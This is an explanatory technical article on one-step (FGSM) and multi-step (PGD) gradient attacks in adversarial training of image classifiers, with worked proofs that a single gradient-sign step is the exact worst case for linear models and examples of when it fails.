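# One-step gradient attacks: exact for linear models, approximate for deep networks, and what follows for adversarial training

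## What do one-step and multi-step attacks compute, and how are they used in training?

Adversarial training is a way of fitting a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change the model's answer. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used ordinary training to fit an image classifier that reached 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Accuracy fell to 3.5% when an attacker could shift every colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Adversarial training guards against such attacks by searching, before each update of the model, for the change to each training example that most increases the model's error, and then fitting the model to the changed examples. The search can take one gradient computation or many, and this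 choice largely determines how much computation the whole method needs.

### The min-max problem

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, the list of its d pixel values) and computes a score for each class. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, one score is enough, because its sign can give the predicted class. A linear classifier computes this score as w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel and b is a constant called the bias. A deep network passes x through many layers with non-linear functions between them, and we write w for all its weights together.

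The loss ℓ(x, y; w) measures how badly the scores fit the true label. It is near zero when the right class scores far above the rest and large when a wrong class scores highest. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right class.

Ordinary training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attack holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓℓ, which has d numbers, one per pixel. Each number is how fast the loss changes as that pixel's value increases. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing derivatives in a network, computes either gradient with one forward and one backward pass.

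Write δ for the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds to x, and ε for the largest size allowed. Adversarial training on n examples is then the problem

minimise over w:  (1/n) Σᵢ max { ℓ(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ; w) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

Mądry and colleagues named the two halves of the problem the inner maximisation and the outer minimisation. The inner maximisation finds, for each training example and with the weights fixed, the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation finds weights that make this worst-case loss small. The formulation is appealing because a small worst-case loss guarantees that no allowed perturbation does much harm. The guarantee holds only if the true maximum has been found, and *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) points out that finding it is NP-hard for deep networks. Practical training therefore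 relies on approximations.

The constraint ‖δ‖ ≤ ε defines the perturbation ball, whose shape depends on the norm. For an image with only two pixels, δ is a point in a plane, and the clean image is at the centre, where δ = 0.

- The max norm is the largest absolute entry of δ. Its ball is a square: each pixel may move by up to ε whatever the other one does.
- The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, and its ball is a disc.
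- The sum of absolute values gives a diamond with its corners on the axes. The two pixels share one budget, and a corner spends all of it on a single pixel.

Most of the work on one-step training uses the max norm, with ε = 8/255 for pixel values between 0 and 1. In d dimensions, a corner of the max-norm ball is √d times farther from the centre, in Euclidean distance, than the middle of a face is. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the factor is about 55.

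### One step and many steps

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, computes the input gradient once, at the clean image, and moves every pixel by the full allowance in the direction that raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓℓ(x, y; w))

Suppose three pixels have gradient entries 0.9, −0.02 and 0.3. FGSM changes them by ε, −ε and ε. The second pixel's gradient entry is 45 times smaller in magnitude than the first's, but the pixel moves just as far because the max norm limits each pixel's change separately.

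Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes K smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. (The name comes from descent on the negative of the loss; the attack climbs.) The update is

δₖ₊₁ = clip( δₖ + α · sign(∇ₓℓ(x + δₖ, y; w)), −ε, ε )

where clipping cuts any entry that has left the interval from −ε to ε back to its nearest end. As a procedure:

1. Set δ to zero, or draw each entry at random between −ε and ε.
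2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + δ.
3. Add α to the entries of δ where the gradient is positive and subtract α where it is negative.
4. Clip δ to the ball, and clip x + δ to the range of valid pixel values.
5. Repeat from step 2 until K steps are done.

FGSM is this procedure with a zero start, K = 1 and α = ε. FGSM-RS also uses K = 1 but starts at a random point. *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) used FGSM-RS with α = 1.25ε to revive one-step training.

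The step size α limits which perturbations a multi-step attack can reach. With α = 2ε, one step moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient to an end of its interval, wherever it started, so the attack can only move between corners of the allowed region. With a very small α, it may never reach the edge. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 at ε = 8, on the 0 to 255 scale. Four steps in the same direction move a pixel from the centre of its interval to the edge, which leaves three for corrections if the gradient changes sign.

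A random start keeps the attack from always following the same path. A restart runs the whole attack again from another random point and keeps whichever perturbation gave the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images to see how much the starting point matters. The end points were far apart, but their losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD reaches about as high a loss as gradient-following methods can on those networks, but it doesn't rule out an isolated maximum with a higher loss that no run came near. They didn't use restarts in training, since each example gets a new random start every time it is used.

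### What each update costs

An ordinary weight update requires one gradient computation per example. Training against a K-step attack requires K more to find δ, so each update requires K + 1 in total, which is two for FGSM and eight for seven-step PGD.

Timings by Wong and colleagues fit this count closely. On one graphics card, an epoch (one pass through the CIFAR-10 training images) took 104.94 seconds with seven-step PGD and 25.36 seconds with FGSM. An epoch took 13.08 seconds with "free" adversarial training, an older method that gets both the weight gradient and the input gradient from one backward pass, so each update takes as much computation as one in ordinary training. PGD therefore took 8.0 times as long as free training, and FGSM took 1.9 times as long.

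FGSM-RS training needs more epochs than PGD training, so its speedup over a full run is smaller than its speedup per epoch. To reach 45% accuracy under attack, FGSM-RS training took 15 epochs and 6.3 minutes, while PGD training took 10 epochs and 17.5 minutes. Wong and colleagues also compare their 6 minutes with the roughly 80 hours of the original PGD recipe, but most of that gap comes from a better learning-rate schedule, lower-precision arithmetic and a different network. Under uniform settings on CIFAR-10, *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) measured 1,996 seconds for FGSM training and 6,954 seconds for PGD training, a factor of 3.5. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the computation required by multi-step attacks on large datasets and deep architectures as the reason for working on one-step methods.

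### From a perturbation to a weight update

After the attack returns a perturbation δ, training replaces the input x with x + δ and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, treating δ as a constant. It then updates the weights with an ordinary gradient descent step.

The weight update treats the worst perturbation δ as fixed, even though δ depends on the weights and will shift when they change. Danskin's theorem, a classical result about functions defined as maxima, justifies this under two conditions. If exactly one perturbation attains the maximum, and the loss is smooth in the weights, then the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that perturbation. The theorem applies only to a true maximiser, so it gives no guarantee for a perturbation that raises the loss a good deal without maximising it.

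When several perturbations tie for worst, a training step against the gradient at one of them can raise the worst-case loss, even if the attack is perfect and however small the learning rate. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed this with a counterexample. It contradicts a corollary that Mądry and colleagues drew from the theorem, that stepping against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss. For example, suppose a model has two weights and two perturbations tie for worst, and the loss has weight gradient (2, 1) at one and (−1, 1) at the other. A small step along (−2, −1) lowers the first loss at rate 5 but raises the second at rate 1, so the worst-case loss rises. A step along (0, −1) would have lowered both. The practical harm seems limited. Latorre and colleagues built a method that picks better directions,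 and it gained robustness faster early in training. But they report that plain PGD training still does better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which are common in image classifiers, and that current theory cannot explain why.

The bigger gap is that attacks on deep networks do not reach the true maximum. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, concede that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply, but note that training works in practice. Mądry and colleagues argue in partial defence that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region around it, so the update at least makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. This is less reassuring when the local maximum is well below the true one. According to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), the weight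 update can then be misleading. The loss at a mediocre perturbation is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so training can lower it without lowering the worst-case loss. One-step training of deep networks can collapse in this way.

### Measuring the result

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a named attack at a named radius. An attack can fail on an image even when another perturbation within the radius would succeed, so the figure is an upper bound on accuracy against the true worst case, and a stronger attack can only bring the bound closer. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Restarts also lower the figure. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their network's accuracy fell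 from 93.2% under one run of forty-step PGD to 90.4% under twenty runs.

Testing happens once, after training, so it can use far more computation than an attack inside the training loop. Wong and colleagues used 50 steps of size 2/255 with 10 random restarts at ε = 8/255, or 500 gradient computations per image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion adopted the same test, with step size α = ε/4, and called it PGD-50-10. Some small experiments still use lighter versions, such as the 20 steps and three restarts in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026).

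Even PGD with many steps can overestimate a model's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed this to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. With a fixed step size, the loss levels off after a few iterations, often below what a better schedule would reach. With the cross-entropy loss, when a network gives the right class a probability very close to 1, the input gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack stops changing the input. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing its predictions. On one network they tested, an improved PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 79.67%, while their full set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

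That set is AutoAttack. It combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls, run on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm run on a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. The drops were comparatively small for plain adversarial training, at 3.00 points for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues and 2.85 for the one-step network of Wong and colleagues. AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench,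 the main public leaderboard, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

Whether one-step or multi-step training appears more robust can depend on the attack used to test them. Pan and Yao compared LIET, a recent one-step method, with multi-step PGD training with weight averaging. On CIFAR-10, LIET had higher accuracy under fifty-step PGD (55.97% to 54.17%) but slightly lower accuracy under AutoAttack (49.99% to 50.49%).

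Multi-step training relies on later gradient steps improving on the first. Seven-step training computes eight gradients per update, while one-step training computes two. If the first step already found the worst perturbation in the ball, the other six steps would be wasted. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, this happens when the input gradient is the same everywhere in the ball. Deep networks do not satisfy this condition in general, but linear classifiers come very close.

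## Why is one gradient-sign step the exact worst case for a linear classifier?

For a linear classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes in length across the max-norm ball, but the signs of its entries stay the same. FGSM uses only those signs, so one step from the clean image reaches the perturbation with the highest loss in the ball.

### The proof

The margin of a binary linear classifier is m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is right. The usual losses depend on the input only through the margin, as does the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is cross-entropy for two classes. We write the loss as h(m) and assume h′(m) < 0 everywhere, so a larger margin always means a smaller loss.

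1. Adding δ to the input changes the margin from m to m + y w·δ. The perturbation affects the loss in no other way.
2. The loss rises as the margin falls, so the worst perturbation is the one that makes y w·δ as small as possible.
3. Written out, y w·δ is the sum over all pixels of y wᵢ δᵢ. The max norm limits each δᵢ separately, so the attacker can minimise each term on its own. The smallest value of the i-th term is −ε|wᵢ|, at δᵢ = −ε y sign(wᵢ).
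4. Adding the terms gives a minimum of −ε Σ|wᵢ|, at δ = −ε y sign(w).
5. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is h′(m) y w. Since h′(m) is negative, the signs of the gradient are −y sign(w). The FGSM step, ε · sign(∇ₓℓ), is therefore the same δ as in step 4.

The worst-case loss is h(m − ε Σ|wᵢ|). The argument works for non-convex h, but it requires a non-zero slope at the clean input, because FGSM has no direction to follow where the gradient is zero. If every weight is non-zero, the worst perturbation is also unique, which is one of the conditions of Danskin's theorem.

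The same δ also maximizes the error count, because a classifier gets an example wrong when the margin is negative, and δ gives the lowest margin that any allowed perturbation can produce. If an example is still classified correctly after FGSM, no other perturbation in the ball can change that. Robust accuracy under FGSM is therefore the true worst-case figure for a linear classifier, not just an upper bound, and more steps, restarts or a stronger attack could not lower it. The proof also shows that a correctly classified example with margin m reaches the decision boundary at a radius of exactly m / Σ|wᵢ|.

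### An example with three weights

Let w = (2, −1, 0.5) and y = +1, and suppose the clean input has margin 0.3. The attacker may change each of the input's three coordinates by up to ε = 0.1.

With the logistic loss, the slope at a margin of 0.3 is −0.426, so the input gradient is about (−0.851, 0.426, −0.213). Its signs are (−, +, −), and FGSM returns δ = (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1). The three terms of y w·δ are −0.2, −0.1 and −0.05, so the margin falls by 0.35, from 0.3 to −0.05, and the predicted label flips.

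The ball is a cube with eight corners, and at each corner the margin changes by ±0.2 ± 0.1 ± 0.05. Only the worst corner flips the label, since the second-worst lowers the margin by only 0.25. For an image with d pixel values, the cube has 2ᵈ corners, and FGSM finds the worst one with a single gradient computation.

Mądry and colleagues describe training on FGSM examples as the result of linearising the inner maximisation, that is, replacing the loss with its straight-line approximation at the clean input. For a linear classifier, this approximation gives the right perturbation but the wrong loss. In the example, the loss at the clean input is 0.554. The approximation predicts 0.703 at the worst corner, but the actual loss there is 0.718 because the logistic loss steepens as the margin falls. The gradient at that corner has the same signs as at the clean input but is about 20% longer. The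 step is therefore exact in the sense that it locates the maximum. Because the true loss is computed at that location, the approximation's error does not affect training.

### The first statement of the result

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took logistic regression, a linear classifier, as the simplest case to study and noted that for it "the fast gradient sign method is exact".

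"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" demonstrates this on MNIST with a logistic regression model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM with ε = 0.25, for pixel values between 0 and 1, raised the model's error from 1.6% on clean images to 99%. The paper considers this radius fair because MNIST images are nearly binary, with each pixel roughly "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read the altered digits easily.

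Since w is the same for every image, the attack on this model uses only two perturbations. It adds −ε sign(w) to every image of one digit and +ε sign(w) to every image of the other. Goodfellow and colleagues printed sign(w) as a picture and remarked that a human observer would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

An attack this simple does so much damage because its effects on the score add up over many pixels. If the input has n pixels and the average absolute weight is a, the score moves by ε·a·n, while no pixel changes by more than ε. Lecture notes from MIT use the same calculation to show that adversarial examples are not unique to deep networks, because setting δᵢ = ε sign(wᵢ) raises a linear model's output by ε Σ|wᵢ|, which is usually large when there are many weights. A model with a linear score failed on 99% of its inputs under this attack, which was evidence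 against the popular suspicion among researchers at the time that deep networks were vulnerable because of their extreme non-linearity.

Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, noise with zero mean has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed weight vector, so it is as likely to help the classifier as to hurt it. If all n weights have the same magnitude a and the noise moves each pixel by +ε or −ε at random, the typical change in the score is ε·a·√n. This is √n times smaller than the worst case, or 28 times smaller for a 28 × 28 MNIST image.

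### PGD ends at the same corner

For a linear classifier, every gradient that PGD computes has the same signs. In the three-weight example, with step size α = 0.04 and a start at the clean input, it proceeds as follows:

| Steps taken | δ | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0.30 |
| 1 | (−0.04, 0.04, −0.04) | 0.16 |
| 2 | (−0.08, 0.08, −0.08) | 0.02 |
| 3 | (−0.10, 0.10, −0.10) | −0.05 |

The third step would bring each entry to 0.12 in absolute value, but clipping reduces it to 0.10. Clipping also undoes any further step, so the perturbation stays at the same corner. FGSM reaches this corner with one gradient computation, while PGD needs three.

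A random start can delay PGD's arrival but not prevent it. Suppose the first entry starts at +0.1, the wrong end of its interval. It has to travel 0.2, which takes five steps of 0.04: 0.06, 0.02, −0.02, −0.06, −0.10. No entry can start farther away, so five steps always suffice. In general, PGD needs at most ε/α steps from the clean input and 2ε/α from a random start, rounded up.

With too few steps, PGD can be weaker than FGSM. After two steps in the table, the margin is still positive, so the example would wrongly be counted as robust under a two-step attack with this step size. The seven-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used in training has a similar but smaller problem. Its steps can move a pixel by 14 in total, but a random start may place the pixel up to 2ε = 16 from where it should end. On a linear classifier, about one pixel in eight would stop short (ignoring the limits of the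 pixel range). The attack would reduce the margin by about 98.4% as much as FGSM on average, while using seven times as many attack gradients.

In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025) prove that FGSM attains the maximum for a linear model under the max norm. They note that PGD reduces to FGSM in this case, since one iteration already solves the inner problem. They extend the remark to many other deep learning methods, because most of these try to solve the inner maximisation better, and no improvement on FGSM is possible for a linear model.

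### Other convex losses and regression

If a loss always falls as the margin grows, an attacker can raise it only by reducing the margin. In regression, a prediction can be too high or too low, so the attacker has two directions to consider. Theorem 1 of Ribeiro and colleagues covers both cases for any norm. The theorem comes from an earlier paper by Ribeiro, Zachariah and colleagues, *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, which contains the proof.

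The theorem uses the dual norm of the weights, ‖w‖∗, which is the largest value of w·δ over perturbations of norm at most 1. For the max norm, this is the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose that the loss ℓ(y, z) is a convex function of the score z for every y. (The theorem also asks for lower semicontinuity, a technical condition that the usual losses satisfy.) Then, leaving out the bias, which only shifts the score,

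max { ℓ(y, w·(x + δ)) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }  =  max { ℓ(y, w·x + s ε‖w‖∗) : s = −1 or +1 }

We can compare the two numbers on the right side instead of searching the ball on the left, which has as many dimensions as the image has pixel values.

As δ ranges over the ball, the score takes exactly the values within ε‖w‖∗ of the clean score. A convex function on a closed interval reaches its maximum at an endpoint. The published proof reaches the same conclusion by writing the convex loss as the upper envelope of a family of straight lines. For each line, the perturbation that maximizes it shifts the score by the full ε‖w‖∗ in one direction or the other, and taking the highest of the lines then recovers the original loss.

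For classification with a decreasing loss, the worse end is always s = −y, which is the result already proved. For squared-error regression, let r = w·x − y be the prediction error on the clean input. The worse end is the one that pushes the prediction farther from the target, and the worst-case loss is

(|r| + ε‖w‖∗)²

If a model with the same three weights and ε = 0.1 predicts 1.2 when the target is 1.0, the clean loss is 0.2² = 0.04. Under the max norm, the attacker can shift the prediction by 0.35 either way. Shifting it up raises the loss to 0.55² = 0.3025, while shifting it down lowers the loss to (−0.15)² = 0.0225.

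The gradient of the squared error with respect to the input is 2r·w, and its signs are sign(r) · sign(w), so FGSM moves the prediction away from the target as long as r is not zero. The theorem only narrows the search to two candidates. The gradient at the clean input points to the worse one because squared error is symmetric about the target. When r is zero, the worst perturbation is still not zero, as *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes, but the gradient gives no direction.

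### The best single step for other norms

The sign function belongs to the max norm. Under another norm, a linear classifier still has an exact one-step attack, but the step has a different form. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, list the solutions for the three common balls. Applied to the margin of the three-weight example, with radius 0.1 in each case, they give:

| Norm | Worst perturbation | δ in the example | Fall in margin |
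|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm | every pixel moves by ε, against the sign of y wᵢ | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.350 |
| Euclidean | length ε, in the direction of −y w | (−0.087, 0.044, −0.022) | 0.229 |
| Sum of absolute values | the pixel with the largest absolute weight takes the whole budget | (−0.1, 0, 0) | 0.200 |

Each fall in the margin is ε times the dual norm of w. The dual of the max norm is the sum of absolute weights, 3.5. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the length of w is √5.25 ≈ 2.291. The dual of the sum norm is the largest absolute weight, 2. Only the max-norm attack lowers the margin by more than 0.3, so only it flips the label. It is stronger here because a radius of 0.1 allows much more change under the max norm, whose cube contains the other two balls, not because the max norm is more dangerous in itself.

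Using one row's step inside another row's ball lowers the margin by less than the best step would. Suppose the attacker shrinks the sign pattern (−, +, −) to a Euclidean length of 0.1. Each entry then has size 0.058, and the margin falls by 0.202 instead of 0.229. If the attacker instead follows the raw gradient inside the max-norm cube until the largest entry reaches 0.1 in size, the step is (−0.1, 0.05, −0.025). The margin then falls by 0.2625 instead of 0.35, because two of the pixels change by less than the allowed 0.1.

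The worst perturbation under the sum norm may not be unique. If several pixels share the largest absolute weight, any split of the budget among them is equally effective, according to *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019).

### Clipping to the pixel range

On images, an attack also clips x + δ to the pixel range, here 0 to 1. For the max norm, this changes the size of the worst case, but FGSM remains exact because each pixel still has its own interval of allowed values, independent of the other pixels, and the worst value is at one end of that interval. FGSM followed by clipping moves each pixel to that end.

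Suppose the first input is 0.04 and the other two are near the middle of the range. The attacker can lower the first input by only 0.04, instead of the full 0.1, before it reaches zero. The margin then falls by 2 × 0.04 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.23, and the label no longer flips. The formula ε Σ|wᵢ| overstates this fall, but the clipped step is still the worst allowed perturbation. The overstatement is large for images such as those in MNIST, where most pixels are at one end of the range and can only move inwards.

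Under the Euclidean norm, a clipped step is no longer the worst case, because the inputs share one budget and clipping leaves part of it unused. With the first input again at 0.04, the Euclidean step from the table would change that input by −0.087, but clipping limits the change to −0.04. The margin then falls by 0.135, whereas using the rest of the budget on the other two inputs would lower it by 0.182 in total.

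The limited pixel range affects the sum norm most. Max-norm attacks can apply the limit after computing the step. For CIFAR-10, a common sum-norm radius is ε = 12, and without the range limit the best step would change one pixel value by 12, although the whole range has width 1. Croce and Hein derived the correct step, which moves pixel values as far as the range allows, in decreasing order of gradient size, until the budget runs out. For images with random pixel values, they found that this step changes more than 2ε entries on average, or more than 24 at this radius. They argue that earlier sum-norm versions of PGD were weak partly because they handled the pixel range only approximately.

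### Linear in the input

The proof assumes that the score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The score can depend on the weights in any way, because the attack holds them fixed.

The two-ends theorem therefore also covers some deep models. If a network has ten layers and no non-linear functions between them, its output is a product of ten matrices applied to x, which is the same as a single weight vector applied to x. An appendix to *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) extends the theorem to this case. If a matrix S maps the input to features and the model applies weights v to them, the score is v·(Sx), and the theorem holds with Sᵀv in place of w. Backpropagation through the layers computes the gradient of this combined map, so FGSM needs no modification. Convolutions, average pooling and the usual rescaling of colour channels are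 also linear, apart from an added constant. Deep networks usually fall outside the theorem because they have non-linear functions, such as ReLU, between their layers.

The attacker changes the input x, so the result requires a model that is linear in x. Some models are called linear but are linear only in the weights that training adjusts. A random-feature classifier multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix, applies a non-linear function such as a cosine to each result, and learns one weight per feature. A kernel machine computes a weighted sum of similarities K(x, xᵢ) between the input and the training examples. Linearity in the weights makes ordinary training of both about as easy as it is for a linear model, but *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) points out that kernel machines are not linear in x.

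One gradient-sign step can miss the worst case even in a nonlinear model with a single feature. Suppose the score is cos(20x), with label y = +1, a clean input x = 0.025 and ε = 0.3. The clean score is cos(0.5), or 0.878. The score is decreasing at this point, so FGSM moves x up by the full 0.3, to 0.325. The score there is cos(6.5), or 0.977, so the attack has made the classifier more confident in the correct label. A step less than half as long, to x = 0.157, would have lowered the score to −1.

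*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) describes the inner maximisation over inputs for kernel models in general as "non-concave and generally intractable". It recovers a closed form by letting the attacker perturb the features instead of the input. Because the model is linear in its features, the worst-case squared error is again (|r| + ε‖f‖)², where ‖f‖ is the norm of the learned function. This value is an upper bound on the squared error under real input changes if the ball of allowed feature shifts contains every shift those changes could cause. It is generally not the exact worst case, because the ball also contains shifts that no input can produce.

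Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their linear theory can be used to analyse random-feature models, and they included one in their experiments. The theory applies there because the random features are the model's input and the attacker perturbs them directly. An attacker who could change only the raw measurements behind the features would face the cosine problem above.

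## What must hold besides linearity for one step to be exact?

The proof that one gradient-sign step is exact relies on four conditions besides a linear score: the loss has a nonzero gradient at the clean input, a single score decides the class, the starting point is suitable, and the step matches the shape of the perturbation ball. If any of these conditions fails, one step can miss the worst case even for a linear model.

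### A loss that slopes at the clean input

The squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m)², is zero once the margin m reaches 1. Suppose an example has margin 2 and the attacker can lower it by up to 1.5. The worst-case margin is then 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.25. But the loss is flat at margin 2, so the input gradient is zero and FGSM returns the clean input, with a loss of 0.

The failure is worse for examples closer to the boundary. At a clean margin of 1.2, the attacker can lower the margin to −0.3, which flips the predicted label and raises the loss to 1.69, but the gradient is still zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged. In this model, every example with a clean margin between 1 and 1.5 is vulnerable but looks robust under FGSM. In FGSM training, examples with a clean margin between 1 and 2.5 contribute no gradient, although all of them have a positive worst-case loss.

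Proposition 6 of Ribeiro and colleagues covers convex, non-increasing losses, and they give the squared hinge as an example. Its closed form, h(m − ε Σ|wᵢ|), is correct here and gives 0.25. They also claim that the gradient-sign step attains this maximum, but that requires h′ < 0. The proof assumes only h′ ≤ 0, and when h′ = 0 the gradient is zero and loses the signs of the weights. All decreasing losses share a worst perturbation, so to fix this, an attacker can compute the step from the logistic loss, or use −ε y sign(w) directly, and then evaluate the squared hinge at the result.

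A random start is a much less reliable fix. With a single input of weight 1.5 and ε = 1, a uniform random start has a one in six chance of lowering the margin from 2 to below 1, where the loss has a nonzero gradient. With 784 equally weighted inputs and the same maximum fall of 1.5, the random changes to the margin mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a fall of 1 almost never happens.

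The logistic loss has a non-zero slope everywhere, but a computer may round it to zero. At margin 17, the slope is about −0.00000004. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) shows that standard code returns zero for the gradient of the true class's score at margins above about 16.6 in single precision, the usual 32-bit format. The limit is about 5.5 in the 16-bit format bf16 and 36.7 in double precision. This happens because the code adds a tiny number to 1 and the sum rounds back to 1.

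The gradients of the rival classes' scores stay nonzero up to a margin of about 88, so between 16.6 and 88 an attack can move in a wrong direction instead of stopping. Suppose a two-class model has weights (3, 1) for the true class and (1, 2) for the rival. The input gradient should be proportional to the difference, (−2, 1), and the step (−ε, ε) lowers the margin by 3ε. If the true class's part rounds to zero, only (1, 2) is left, and FGSM moves by (ε, ε), which raises the margin by ε. Barron and colleagues were studying training instabilities, but the same rounding error affects attacks.

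An attacker can still overcome margins this large. If a linear model on MNIST has an average absolute weight of 0.1, an attack with ε = 0.25 lowers the margin by 0.1 × 784 × 0.25 = 19.6. An example with margin 17 is therefore vulnerable, but it would look robust if the gradient computation failed.

The same problem occurs in deep networks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which applies adversarial attacks to voting, traces zero input gradients to 32-bit arithmetic in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identifies underflow and rounding as key reasons why cross-entropy attacks overestimate robustness, and proposes a loss that rescales the scores to reduce the error. On a CIFAR-10 network whose input gradient was zero in almost every entry, Croce and Hein made PGD effective again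 just by dividing the scores by a constant. This division is harmless for a two-class linear model because it changes the length of the gradient but not its signs.

### Only one rival class

With more than two classes, a linear model has a weight vector for each class, and Goodfellow and colleagues noted that usually no single perturbation aligns with all of them. The cross-entropy gradient is a weighted sum of directions, one for each incorrect class. Each direction raises that class's score relative to the true class, and its weight is the probability the model assigns to that class. At the clean input, this sum can favour a class that no allowed perturbation could give the highest score.

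Suppose a model takes a single input x, with x = 0 and ε = 1. The true class always scores 0, rival A scores δ − 1.5, and rival B scores −3δ − 2.8.

| δ | Score of A | Score of B | Cross-entropy loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | −2.8 | 0.250 | correct |
| +1 | −0.5 | −5.8 | 0.476 | correct |
| −1 | −2.5 | 0.2 | 0.834 | wrong |

At the clean input, the model gives A a probability of 0.174 and B a probability of 0.047. As δ increases, A's score rises at rate 1 and B's falls at rate 3, so the slope of the loss is 0.174 − 3 × 0.047, or about 0.03. FGSM therefore sets δ to +1. This raises the loss but leaves the prediction correct, whereas setting δ to −1 would have changed the prediction to B.

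More steps do not help, because the loss is lowest at δ = −0.05 and rises towards both ends. PGD from the clean input therefore climbs to +1 and stays there. With a uniform random start and small steps, PGD finds the misclassification only if it starts below −0.05, which happens about 47% of the time. Two random starts raise the chance to 72%.

The direction also depends on the scale of the scores when there are several rival classes. Halving all three scores leaves every prediction unchanged, but it makes the slope at the clean input negative, so FGSM moves to −1. Halving helps in this example, but scaling the scores up would do harm.

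Checking each rival class separately determines exactly whether an attack can succeed. The lead of rival j over the true class is a linear function of the input, with weights wⱼ − w_y. One gradient-sign step maximises this lead, raising it by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of wⱼ − w_y. In the example, the largest possible lead is −0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, and the input is vulnerable because B's is positive. If every rival's largest lead were negative, no perturbation in the ball could change the prediction. A ten-class problem needs nine such steps, one for each rival.

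Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, built an attack for deep networks on this idea, aiming each restart at a different rival. They prove that the attack always finds an optimal perturbation for a linear model if there is at least one restart per rival. The theorem holds when the attacker maximises the largest lead of any rival. As worded, it also covers cross-entropy, but the argument does not apply there because cross-entropy adds up contributions from all the rivals.

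In a linear model with two classes, the perturbation that lowers the margin most also raises the loss most, but with three classes these can be different perturbations. Suppose a model has two input features, ε = 1, and the two rival classes lead the true class by 2δ₁ − 0.1δ₂ − 1 and −0.1δ₁ + 2δ₂ − 1. Attacking each rival separately gives the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where one rival leads by 1.1 and the cross-entropy is 1.40. At (1, 1), both rivals lead by only 0.9, but the cross-entropy is 1.78. Plain FGSM happens to go to (1, 1).

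Taking one step per rival class therefore gives the exact robust accuracy of a multi-class linear model, but it does not solve the inner maximisation for training on cross-entropy. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem would have to be extended to several outputs to cover this case. Until then, they suggest the traditional approach of reducing the task to two-class problems, such as by training one classifier per class against all the rest.

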